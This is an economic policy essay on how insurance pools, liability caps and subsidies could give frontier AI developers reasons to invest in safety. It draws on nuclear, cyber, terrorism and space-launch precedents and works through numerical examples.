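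## Dividing the bill among developers so that safety pays

Charging every member of a pool the same premium makes safer companies pay towards their rivals' risks. It also weakens each member's reason to become safer, even if the pool as a whole charges exactly the fair price.

Suppose four developers insure their losses between $1 billion and $15 billion through one pool. Each faces the disasters in the earlier example, so each adds $60.4 million a year to the pool's expected losses, and the pool must collect $241.6 million a year. One developer then halves its risk. The pool's expected payout falls by $30.2 million a year however the members split the bill, but the split determines whose premiums fall.

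| How the pool splits the bill | Developer's bill before | Bill after it halves its risk | Its saving | Saving for the other three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $60.4m | $52.85m | $7.55m | $22.65m |
| By computing power, if the developer uses 40% of the total | $96.64m | $84.56m | $12.08m | $18.12m |
| By computing power, if it uses 10% | $24.16m | $21.14m | $3.02m | $27.18m |
| By risk | $60.4m | $30.2m | $30.2m | 0 |

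Under equal shares, the safer developer pays $52.85 million for an expected loss of $30.2 million. The difference of $22.65 million is a *cross-subsidy*, a payment from one member towards another's risk. The pool's premiums still add up to its expected payout, so a regulator who looked only at the total would find nothing wrong.

If halving its risk costs a developer $20 million a year, it will do so only when the pool charges by risk. Under equal shares, each of the four developers would be $10.2 million better off if they all halved their risk. But each would do better still by leaving the work to the other three, which would save it $22.65 million without spending anything itself.

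If the bill is split by computing power or revenue, an accountant can check the figures. But this rewards developers for being small. The developer with 40% of the computing power could cut its bill by about $6 million by using a tenth less, even if the smaller model were just as dangerous. Under a revenue split, a developer would pay a lot for a safe model that sells well and nothing for a dangerous one still in the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, which brings in no revenue.

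Charging by risk rewards a safety improvement only to the extent that the risk rating detects it. If the rating detects half of the improvement, the developer saves $15.1 million, and the $20 million measure is again not worth buying.

### Making rivals pay for one another

Equal shares do give members a reason to care about a rival's safety, since each saves $7.55 million when the rival becomes safer. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes using that motive. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

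Suppose each of the four developers could raise $10 billion before going bankrupt, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $100 billion disaster. If one of them caused a disaster, it would pay $10 billion, and the other three would owe the remaining $90 billion but could pay only $30 billion. Victims would receive $40 billion, compared with $10 billion if only the responsible developer were liable. The other $60 billion of harm would still go uncompensated.

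The scheme affects the developers less directly. Each one's expected cost rises from $10 million to $40 million a year, but $30 million of that comes from its rivals' disasters. A developer that halves its own risk still saves only $5 million a year, the same as without the scheme, because its own disaster would bankrupt it either way. Its three rivals also save $5 million each. The scheme therefore makes a developer safer mainly if its rivals press it to reduce its risk so that they can save their combined $15 million a year.

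Friedman expects developers to make agreements on testing, outside audits and shared safety tools. He suggests exempting these agreements from competition law. He also argues that if one developer became more reckless because others would share the bill, those others would watch it more closely.

Friedman would make riskier companies pay a larger share of the rivals' debt, which could add a direct incentive to be safe. In a $25 billion disaster, the other three developers would owe $15 billion, or $5 billion each if their risk ratings were equal. A developer rated half as risky as the other two would owe only $3 billion. If each of its three rivals had a 0.1% annual chance of causing such a disaster, the better rating would save it $6 million a year on average. The rating would save it nothing in the $100 billion disaster, because all three would go bankrupt anyway.

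But he suggests basing the rating on computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the numbers adjusted during training) and revenue from AI products. All three measure size more than care. He also warns that a safety rule based on a fixed number of parameters could become outdated once smaller models are dangerous. A formula that used parameter counts to divide the debt would have the same problem.

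The scheme must also specify when the rivals start paying. Friedman thinks the cleanest rule is to wait until the responsible developer has used up its own money. He would consider exceptions, for example to save a company close to a major safety breakthrough, and suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans in such cases. However, having rivals pay earlier weakens a developer's incentive to reduce its own risk. If the rivals paid everything above $5 billion and were never repaid, a developer would save only $2.5 million a year by halving its risk.

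The American nuclear industry offers one test of whether sharing the cost of accidents makes rivals monitor each other. Since 1975 its operators have had to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, through retrospective premiums that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can demand from every reactor licensee. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the operators did not create a mutual insurer or an effective safety body of their own until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they also began paying premiums in advance. One industry's history isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the remote prospect of having to pay may not be enough to make competitors inspect each other. Inspection would also require AI developers to show their rivals valuable secrets.

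### Clubs, mutuals and compulsory pools

Shipowners insure each other through mutual clubs, which Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, traces to a British law of 1854. The law exposed owners to claims for injured crew, passengers and other people's property. Ordinary marine insurers didn't want to cover these claims, so in 1855 a group of owners started a common fund. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships.

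The clubs divide large claims in layers. A club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, and all twelve share the part above that. They also buy reinsurance together, which for 2025–26 extends their cover to $3.1 billion per claim. Members have agreed to contribute more if a claim exceeds that, up to about $9 billion. Owners must meet standards for safety and crew training, and a club can raise a careless owner's contribution or refuse to cover its ships.

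Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and employment. Companies that sell or use AI systems would have to join above a certain size, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Their contributions would rise with the number of people affected and fall with good safety practices. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would pay above that. The design suits biased hiring software or faulty medical advice much better than an engineered pandemic, which would cause losses far above $500 million.

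In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) favours a single mutual for the developers of the most advanced models. Its members would pay premiums based on their risk and how much they used their models, and would get any surplus back. They understand the technology better than outside insurers and could lend the mutual their engineers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. That is encouraging, but famous successes show little about how often mutuals fail to improve safety.

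A mutual could also replace the incentive lost under equal shares by making the $20 million measure a condition of cover. Each of the four members would pay $20 million and save $30.2 million, so all of them would have a reason to vote for the rule.

But the same four companies could vote for rules that mainly hurt a new competitor. American law exempts insurers from much of competition policy but not from the ban on boycotts, so, as Trout notes, the mutual could not arbitrarily keep a company out. He is also right that no single member would control its board, but the four might still agree among themselves. They would all benefit from a low estimate of their risk if the public paid for losses above the policy limit. An independent body should therefore set the ratings and approve the conditions.

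If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government could require insurers to cover them through a *joint underwriting association*, in which many insurers each take part of a risk that none of them wants alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* presents the association as a threat that would encourage developers to form a mutual, because the association's premiums would be higher. Insurers interviewed for the paper suggested that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6–10% of the policy limit a year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18–30 million a year, compared with a fair premium of $7.8 million for the same cover at the bottom of the four-disaster example. The paper predicts that insurers would refuse to sell cover above about $500 million unless they had to.

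Either kind of pool would probably be the only insurer, which is a drawback if victims must prove negligence. Courts often judge a company's conduct by comparing it with normal practice in the industry. If one developer adopted an expensive new safeguard, its rivals, which the pool also insures, might look negligent for not having it. The pool could then have a financial reason to discourage the safeguard. The paper therefore favours strict liability, under which the pool can reduce its payouts only by preventing harm or disputing what caused it.

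### How much risk four companies can share

Even a well-run pool may not make catastrophe cover much cheaper, because it would have so few members. The standard used earlier requires an insurer to survive all but one year in 1,000. To meet it, an insurer covering one developer's layer needs the full $14 billion, so four separate insurers would need $56 billion between them.

If the developers' disasters were independent, a pool could meet the same standard with $14 billion, because two members would claim in the same year only about once in 4,500 years. At the earlier capital cost of 6%, each developer's annual capital charge would fall from $840 million to $210 million, still more than three times the fair premium. If one shared weakness made all four fail together, the pool would need $56 billion again, and its members would save nothing on capital.

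The truth is probably somewhere in between, since developers train their own models but use similar methods. Trout accepts that pooling doesn't work very well for catastrophic risks. He supports pooling mainly because an insurer with a lot of money at stake would have a strong reason to study the danger and insist on precautions.

Adding more insurers is another way to spread the risk. American Nuclear Insurers, the joint underwriting association for nuclear power, describes its purpose as spreading a relatively small number of risks over a large number of insurance companies. It draws on many American insurers, foreign reinsurers and the power companies' own mutual. A $14 billion loss divided equally among 100 insurers would cost each $140 million, whether or not the AI developers' risks were linked.

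A mutual can't do this without buying reinsurance, because its owners are also its customers. If a member caused a catastrophe and investors lost faith in the whole AI industry, the mutual would need money from the other members just when they were least able to contribute. The shipowners' clubs are safer because a collision in one port rarely reduces the value of ships elsewhere.

### Insurance from a company's own subsidiary

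A large developer might avoid any pool by buying cover from a captive, an insurer it owns. Trout says Google and Microsoft already do this. The premium would only move money from one part of the company to another. If the captive charged $6 million for cover with an expected payout of $60.4 million, the price would look heavily subsidised, but no outsider would lose money by undercharging or have a reason to correct the price.

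Requiring the captive to hold the full $14 billion in safe assets would fix part of the problem. Victims could count on the money, and the company would lose its own $14 billion in a disaster. Halving the risk would then be worth $30.2 million a year to the company, the same as under a risk-based premium.

However, the company would act on its own estimate of the risk. If it believed that its models were ten times safer than they are, it would expect to save only $3 million and would refuse to spend $20 million on the safety measure. An independent insurer with a more accurate estimate would charge the full premium regardless of what the company believed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the founders of AI start-ups are particularly likely to be overconfident, and partly for that reason it opposes letting captives satisfy an insurance mandate. It also recommends requiring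 insurers to have a high financial rating. A captive has less reason than other insurers to worry about losing such a rating, since it sells nothing to the public.

A complete ban on captives may be stricter than necessary. Captives can buy reinsurance, and a reinsurer that took most of the risk would have to estimate that risk itself. A regulator could accept a captive that reinsured most of its risk, provided that the reinsurer was independent and the regulator could see the price it charged.

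### When insurance has made companies safer

All these arrangements assume that developers respond to an insurer's prices or rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs moral hazard against the care that an insurer's prices, inspections and conditions encourage. Insurance can make customers safer overall only if they were already taking too little care.

According to the paper, that is likely to be most common with rare catastrophes that hurt bystanders. A company whose product injures its customers may lose their business, but bystanders weren't buying anything from it. Such disasters are also easy to ignore until one happens. Insurers give more attention to a few very large policies than to thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

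Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have increased harm in some cases and had at best a weak benefit in others, but it seems to have reduced harm from catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks. The paper contrasts this with a public oil spill fund financed by a fixed tax on every barrel. Such a fund compensates victims but gives an oil company no reason to be more careful with each barrel. Dividing an AI pool's bill by computing power has the same weakness.

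Other kinds of insurance have a mixed record of reducing risk. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, though they were already safer than average when they volunteered. Another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Insurers of company directors have often failed to prevent misconduct, and some employment insurers have focused on teaching employers how to avoid lawsuits.

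### Nuclear ratings

Nuclear insurance is the closest comparison to an AI pool because it has few customers, very large possible losses and almost no claims. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each plant, and their findings affect the plant's *engineering rating factor*, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, this factor correlates with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's mostly private safety index. The insurers therefore seem able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

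If an AI pool could add a surcharge of up to 40% (an assumed figure), a developer with a basic premium of $60.4 million would save about $24 million a year by reducing its surcharge from the maximum to zero, enough to pay for the $20 million measure. But a developer with no surcharge would save nothing by becoming safer.

The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of their apparent foresight may have been ordinary caution, since premiums include loadings, and an analyst who doesn't remove all of them will overestimate the risk the insurers expected.

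It is harder to show that the ratings made plants safer. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold and gives insurers much of the credit. But American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the insurer's inspections as a supplement to those by the federal regulator and the industry's monitoring body. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, likewise treats nuclear insurance as part of a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. Nobody can observe how the same plants would have performed with the regulator alone. The nuclear record is good evidence that specialists can rate a few complex sites, but weaker evidence that a surcharge changes how the sites' owners behave.

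### What cyber insurers did about security

Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. In 2012 the American government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts for them, spreading good security practices. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires, but most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security could expect to pay about the same as before.

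CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature without ever developing a good way to check what customers said about their safeguards. Insurers can use a questionnaire to ask whether a company encrypts its data, but they can't easily find out that way whether it does so properly. A company may require a second form of identification at login but forget to switch it on for some old accounts. A thorough inspection needs expensive specialists, and insurers competing for customers in a growing market tend to avoid the cost. AI systems are, if anything, harder to inspect than a company's cyber defences.

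Insurers can also reduce their payouts without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, they sometimes supply lawyers who keep its causes off the record, so the company learns less about how to prevent the next one. Trout accepts this criticism and recommends disclosure rules and clearer liability as remedies.

Cyber insurers have at least set prices that cover their claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that their average *loss ratio* (claims divided by premiums) was 32.4% in 2017, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion that year. Among the specialist insurers that write the most complicated policies, only about the worst 5% had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Their ratios rarely exceeded about 130%, and most of these insurers recovered within a year or two.

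We can learn little about safety from these figures. Suppose that 80 careful companies each have a 2% chance of an attack each year and 20 careless ones each have a 10% chance. If everyone pays the same premium, an insurer that accepts only careful companies will have a loss ratio little more than half that of an insurer that accepts everyone. But the 100 companies will still suffer an average of 3.6 attacks a year between them. Insurers' loss ratios could therefore differ because some insurers select customers better, without any company becoming safer. Exclusions for catastrophes also keep ratios down, as does overcharging, which the paper itself gives as a possible explanation for ratios below 40%.

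Trout blames the surge in ransomware claims on the COVID-19 pandemic, which moved office work into homes with weak cybersecurity, and points out that loss ratios later returned to normal. Schwarcz and Wolff blame attackers' changing methods. They say the surge began in 2019, and if so, the pandemic can't have started it.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about AI cover because cyber insurance grew from almost nothing into a business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone. That growth answers doubts about whether insurers will sell AI policies, but not the objection from Schwarcz and Wolff, who agree that the cyber market grew but deny that it did much for security.

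Trout's better reply is that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on a few precautions that every customer must take. He also proposes a very different market for frontier AI. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers, so each has little reason to pay for research that its rivals can copy. An AI catastrophe pool would have more reason to fund research, because it would have only a handful of customers and no competitors, and one bad decision could cost it billions.

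AI developers resemble nuclear operators in their number and the size of the losses, but they are closer to cyber customers in how quickly their technology changes and in the role of deliberate attackers. Given the nuclear precedent, it is reasonable to expect a specialised pool to inspect developers more seriously than cyber insurers inspected their customers. The cyber precedent is a good reason to doubt that the pool's ratings would keep up with the technology, at least at first.

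### If premiums can't follow safety

Suppose the pool can measure how much each developer uses its models but not how carefully. If it charges a developer $60.4 million for its current use, the developer can save about $6 million by cutting that use by a tenth, but nothing by halving its risk through better safeguards. Trout rightly argues that such a crude price is still useful, because it makes developers pay in advance for part of the danger and discourages excessive use. A fair total price moves the cost from taxpayers and victims to developers, and it can stop a model whose expected harm exceeds its value. A subsidy would weaken both effects, and neither a subsidy nor a fair price would do much to improve safeguards.

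Rules would have to make developers take care. The pool could make the $20 million measure a condition of cover and send inspectors to check it, as nuclear insurers do. A condition is easier to apply than a risk-based premium because inspectors only have to check that a safeguard is present and working, not estimate how many disasters it prevents. But competing insurers would be tempted to drop an expensive condition to win customers, so there should be either a single pool or a legal minimum that applies to every insurer.

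Schwarcz and Wolff would rely on the law itself, beginning with compulsory incident reports, audits and tests. They admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same problems as insurers. California took a step in this direction in September 2025 with a law that, by their account, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards but doesn't focus on making them liable for harm. Insurers need the same information to set premiums, so a government can make reporting compulsory without first deciding who is right about insurance.

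The penalty for breaking a condition of catastrophe cover has to come before the disaster. Ordinary insurers may refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy, but after an AI catastrophe that would deny the victims compensation. Afroze would have the pool pay the victims first and then recover the money from the company at fault. This works for a $50 million claim, but not for a $14 billion one if the developer is bankrupt. If an inspector found a required safeguard missing, the pool could instead add a surcharge at once and tell the regulator, which could stop the developer from running the model until it had fixed the problem.

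## Choosing how a subsidy is delivered

A government that decides to bear part of the cost of catastrophe insurance, for example because AI brings wider benefits, still has to choose how to deliver the subsidy. The choice matters because several forms of subsidy would leave a developer paying the same amount but with very different incentives to take care.

In the four-disaster example, the fair premiums for $100 billion of cover total $180 million a year, of which $93.5 million is for the layer from $15 billion to $100 billion. If the developer gets that layer free, its bill falls to $86.5 million. Suppose the developer could also spend $30 million a year on containment that halves the chance of the two largest disasters. This would be worth having because it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. Each form of help in the table starts by cutting the bill to $86.5 million.

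| Form of help | Who bears the cost of the top layer | When it shows in a cash budget | What containment saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap at $15bn | Uncompensated victims | Never | $8.3m |
| Free government layer | Taxpayers | After a disaster | $8.3m |
| Government layer, repaid after a loss | Taxpayers, then developers | After a disaster, with repayments later | $13.8m |
| Discount of 52% on the whole premium | Taxpayers and the developer | Every year | $26.4m |
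| Fixed grant of $93.5m | Taxpayers | Every year | $55m |

Only the fixed grant makes containment worth buying.

A *liability cap* is a legal maximum on what the responsible party must pay for one event. It needs no public money, so it is easy to pass, but victims lose whatever they could have collected above the cap. A developer with $15 billion of insurance and $10 billion of its own assets could pay $25 billion towards a $100 billion disaster, so a cap at $15 billion would cost victims $10 billion. If the developer would otherwise have had to insure the full $100 billion, the same cap would cost them $85 billion.

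With a free government layer, the victims get their money and taxpayers bear the loss. The developer has no more reason to take care than under the cap, because it pays nothing for the top layer either way. Charging half the fair price would help if the price varied with the risk. Containment would then save the developer $31.6 million, just enough to cover its cost.

Repayment after a loss depends on the developer surviving, which limits its appeal as a fair compromise. If the developer could raise only $10 billion, and the top layer has a 0.11% chance of paying out each year, its expected repayment is at most $11 million a year. Other developers could repay the rest, but that would not make the first one more careful.

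A fixed grant can have the same expected cost as a free top layer, though it looks the most expensive option because it appears in the budget every year. If the government also sells the top layer, it gets much of the money back as premiums. Suppose the developer takes the grant and buys containment. The government pays the $93.5 million grant and collects $46.8 million in premiums for the top layer, which now has an expected payout of $46.8 million. Its expected net cost is $93.5 million, the same as for the free layer, but the two worst disasters are half as likely.

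Direct support can also go to insurers. CSIS reports that in March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national risk-reserve system to support it. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content, but this is very different from catastrophe cover.

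### Nuclear power's liability cap

The best-known example of a liability cap is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 because the threat of enormous claims was keeping private companies out of nuclear power. Under the current scheme, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site must have the most liability insurance available, now $500 million. If an accident causes more damage than that, operators owe an equal share of the excess for each large commercial reactor in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor.

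With 95 reactors, these retrospective premiums add up to $15.0 billion. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Each reactor pays at most $24.7 million a year, so collecting the whole layer would take more than six years. This annual limit protects the operators' finances but could delay compensation to victims.

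In return for the cap, operators accept all liability for damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Victims therefore don't have to prove that anyone was careless, which can take years after a complicated technical accident.

Supporters also argue that operators would not agree to pay for one another's accidents without a limit. An insurer's representative told a Senate hearing in 2002 that very few utilities, if any, would accept unlimited responsibility for an accident on the other side of the country. In a scheme that relies on rivals' money, this is a convincing reason to limit each rival's share, but not to let the company that caused the accident keep any assets it has left.

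The size of the shared layer also depends on how many reactors are running. The U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* counted 103 in the mid-2000s, each owing up to $95.8 million. Eight fewer are running now, which at today's share per reactor reduces the layer by almost $1.3 billion. AI has far fewer potential members. Five developers would have to owe $3 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion.

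If an American nuclear accident did more than $16.3 billion of damage, Congress would decide whether to pay the rest. The law commits it to consider the matter but does not specify where the money would come from. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan above $200 billion, which is more than twelve times the American scheme's limit.

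### Whether the cap made operators careless

Equal retrospective premiums give an operator almost no reason to prevent a large accident. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year (an invented figure) of an accident that uses up the whole shared layer. The reactor's expected cost to the layer is $1.5 million a year, but its operator pays only one ninety-fifth of that. Halving the risk would save the operator about $7,900 a year in expected retrospective premiums and the other reactors' owners about $742,000.

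The operator has a stronger reason to be careful because it would lose its own reactor in an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to about $71 million in liability claims and legal expenses, all covered by the first layer of insurance. Arceneaux and colleagues put the cost of cleaning up the plant at about $973 million, nearly fourteen times as much.

The US Supreme Court relied partly on this point when it upheld the Act in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. A lower court had found that the cap tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the cap did not weaken the licensing rules and because the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. It also thought a guaranteed fund and Congress's promise of further action were a fair substitute for suing a company that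 might soon run out of money.

That reasoning applies poorly to AI. A developer whose model helps someone design a virus still has its model and data centres afterwards. It would lose customers and might lose any licence it needed to operate, but it would not have a wrecked plant to clean up. Frontier AI also has nothing like the reactor licensing and inspection that the Court described. A cap at the nuclear level would therefore remove a larger share of an AI developer's reasons to take care than of a reactor operator's.

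The court was deciding whether Congress could reasonably have chosen a cap, not whether the cap was the best choice. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that operators have less financial incentive to prevent the largest releases than smaller ones, since their liability may be the same for both.

### The fee for federal cover

Until 1982 the government also provided a layer of cover. The 1957 Act required reactor operators to buy all the private insurance available, then $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million on top. Operators paid the government a yearly fee of $30 for each 1,000 kilowatts of a reactor's thermal power, the rate at which it produces heat.

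A reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power would have paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of federal cover. That price was actuarially fair if accidents at the reactor were expected to use up the full $500 million about once in 5,600 years.

Congress began to replace the federal layer in 1975, when it introduced the retrospective premiums. Each new reactor increased the shared layer by up to $5 million and reduced the government's promise by the same amount. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the operators could supply $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this reached the original limit of $560 million, so the government's layer for large reactors ended without another vote.

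Large reactors still pay a token fee of at least $100 a year. Reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical power still have federal cover and mostly pay the old rate, which has never risen with inflation. A reactor with 250 megawatts of thermal power would pay $7,500 a year for at least $486 million of cover. That premium would be actuarially fair only if the whole amount were needed no more than about once in 65,000 years.

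Size thresholds of this kind can give companies a reason to build below them. Price-Anderson also counts several small reactors at one plant as a single reactor when it sets retrospective premiums, if each produces 100–300 megawatts and the whole plant no more than 1,300. In a Congressional Research Service example, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of $995.6 million. An AI scheme that exempted models below some level of computing power could likewise give companies a reason to keep their models below that level.

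### How large the nuclear subsidy is

Economists' estimates of what the cap is worth to reactor operators differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| General Accounting Office, 1975 | $0.3–0.4 million (in 2001 dollars) |
| Dubin and Rothwell, for the years before 1982 | $60 million |
| The same, after Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | $6–15 million |
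| Energy Information Administration | About $30 million (in 1991 dollars) |
| Figure usually credited to Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | $0.6 million |

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, valued the losses above the liability cap by fitting a curve to the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. In a comment on the paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and so overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting the error reduces the estimated subsidy from $60 million to between $6 million and $15 million.

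The $2.3 million figure is too small to be a correction of the $60 million figure. It probably refers to the years after 1988, when Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion. People who quote the two figures as rival estimates are almost certainly mixing two periods.

Even with the contracts read correctly, the method is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Suppose the yearly chance that a loss exceeds x dollars, for any x above $160 million, is:

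P(L > x) = 0.001 × ($160 million ÷ x)^β

The number β sets how quickly large losses become rarer. The log-logistic curve that Dubin and Rothwell used behaves in much the same way for large losses. The expected harm between a cap of $560 million and a maximum loss of $1 trillion is $1.2 million a year if β is 1, and $167,000 if β is 1.5. Both curves give the same chance of a loss above $160 million, so ordinary insurance premiums can't show which is right. Under today's cap of $16.3 billion, the two figures are $659,000 and $28,000. A higher cap makes the subsidy smaller but widens the relative gap between the estimates, because what remains depends entirely on guesses about very rare accidents.

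The other estimates come second-hand, through critics of nuclear power. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, describes the 1975 estimate, which assumed that insurers refunded two thirds of the premiums after ten years without an accident. Grist, an environmental magazine, reports the Energy Information Administration's figure and says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 1983 that the cap was a subsidy, but did not try to measure it. The critics' inclusion of a low figure suggests that they did not just pick the highest ones.

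The commission's accident models provide another check. Arceneaux and colleagues list the costliest accident that analysts projected for each of eight reactors. The most expensive, at the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan, has a 0.00072% chance of happening each year and would cause $56.8 billion of economic damage outside the plant. That is $40.5 billion above today's cap, so the expected uncovered harm is about $290,000 a year. For four of the eight reactors, the projected damage is below the cap, so the expected uncovered harm is zero.

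This check leaves out other accidents that could exceed the cap, and accident models can miss things. If a $200 billion accident had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, it alone would add $1.8 million to the expected uncovered harm. For the present cap, a subsidy between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars per reactor-year seems most plausible. The $60 million figure should not be used for today's scheme.

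### Whether a scheme can earn money and still be a subsidy

Trout and colleagues report that the government earned modest net revenue from Price-Anderson. This is compatible with a subsidy, because the two concern different layers. The government collected fees for its $500 million layer and never paid a claim on it. The subsidy estimates are based on the harm above the cap, for which operators paid nothing.

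The revenue doesn't prove that the fee was high enough even for the federal layer. If 80 reactors had operated throughout the 25 years to 1982, and a fee of $90,000 had been exactly fair, there would have been a 70% chance of no claim. If the fair fee had been twice as high, the chance would still have been about 49%.

Geoffrey Rothwell later concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy", according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. The government has not paid operators, but it has relieved them of a cost, which is why an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls Price-Anderson an implicit subsidy. Rothwell argues more convincingly that without the Act, an operator would insure what it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets, so victims might receive less than they do now.

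Both sides can be right, because the Act probably leaves victims better off than unlimited liability would when companies can go bankrupt, but it still subsidises operators compared with a rule that made them pay for all the harm they might cause.

### Terrorism cover in America and Britain

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program charges insurers nothing in advance. Congress created it in 2002, after the 11 September 2001 attacks led insurers to withdraw terrorism cover. Insurers must offer that cover to their business customers, and in return the government shares the largest losses.

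Congress set the current terms in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2019. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the covered lines of business the year before. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

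An insurer with $5 billion of premiums and $6 billion of losses would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $2 billion. The government would pay the other $4 billion. If the industry's own losses were below a set threshold of tens of billions of dollars, the Treasury would have to recover 140% of its payment, or $5.6 billion, through a surcharge on business policies across the country. After larger attacks, the Treasury can choose whether to recover the rest.

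Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy. That description is accurate for the very largest attacks, but after a smaller one taxpayers would get back more than they paid. Other policyholders would bear the cost, including shops in small towns that terrorists are unlikely to attack. Insurers and the owners of landmark buildings still receive a subsidy, but much of it comes from other businesses.

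The same report cites evidence that the programme has created moral hazard, and CSIS repeats the claim from it. This could happen because, above its deductible, an insurer saves only 20 cents of each dollar of loss that a customer's precautions prevent. If better barriers around a building would avoid $100 million of damage, the insurer saves $20 million and can offer only a correspondingly small discount. A surcharge collected later from everyone does not restore the other 80 cents.

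Britain's Pool Re started in 1993, after the Provisional IRA's bombing campaign drove commercial reinsurers out of the market. It is also a public backstop, but insurers pay for it before an attack, through premiums that build up a fund. Pool Re pays the Treasury for promising to lend it money if the fund runs out. For many years its rates were higher in central London than in rural areas, so cover cost more for the buildings at most risk.

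Charging AI developers in advance makes them pay something even if they later go bankrupt, and it lets the government vary the price with risk. But a fund alone would not cover a catastrophe. If five developers each paid $93.5 million a year for the top layer, the fund would hold about $9.4 billion after 20 years, before interest. That is only 11% of one $85 billion payout, so the government would still have to pay most of it.

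### Rocket launches

The US government gives commercial space launch operators a free layer of cover that is probably worth very little. If claims from the public exceed the insurance that the operator has to carry, federal law allows the government to pay up to $1.5 billion more in 1989 prices, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress would have to approve the money first. The operator is liable for any claims above that, without a cap.

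The free layer costs the government little because the required insurance already covers almost all losses. If the chance of a loss above that insurance is below the regulators' threshold of 1 in 10 million, the government's promise has an expected cost of at most $400 per launch.

An AI scheme could not copy this unless it required far more insurance. In the four-disaster example, even a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which is a thousand times the launch threshold. A free government layer above $15 billion would be worth $93.5 million a year to the developer.

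### A cap for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a liability cap for AI developers, modelled on the nuclear one but potentially much higher. The paper argues that, although a cap seems to invite carelessness, developers would have more at stake than they do now if the government set the cap well above what they could pay themselves and made them insure up to it, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. The developer would also be strictly liable, and nobody else in the supply chain could be sued, so insurers would spend less on lawyers.

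The level of the cap makes a large difference to containment, which prevents $100 million of expected harm a year in the example.

| Cap, with compulsory cover up to it | Fair premium | What containment saves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $15bn | $86.5m | $8.3m |
| $100bn | $180m | $55m |
| $200bn | $190m | $60m |
| No cap | $270m | $100m |

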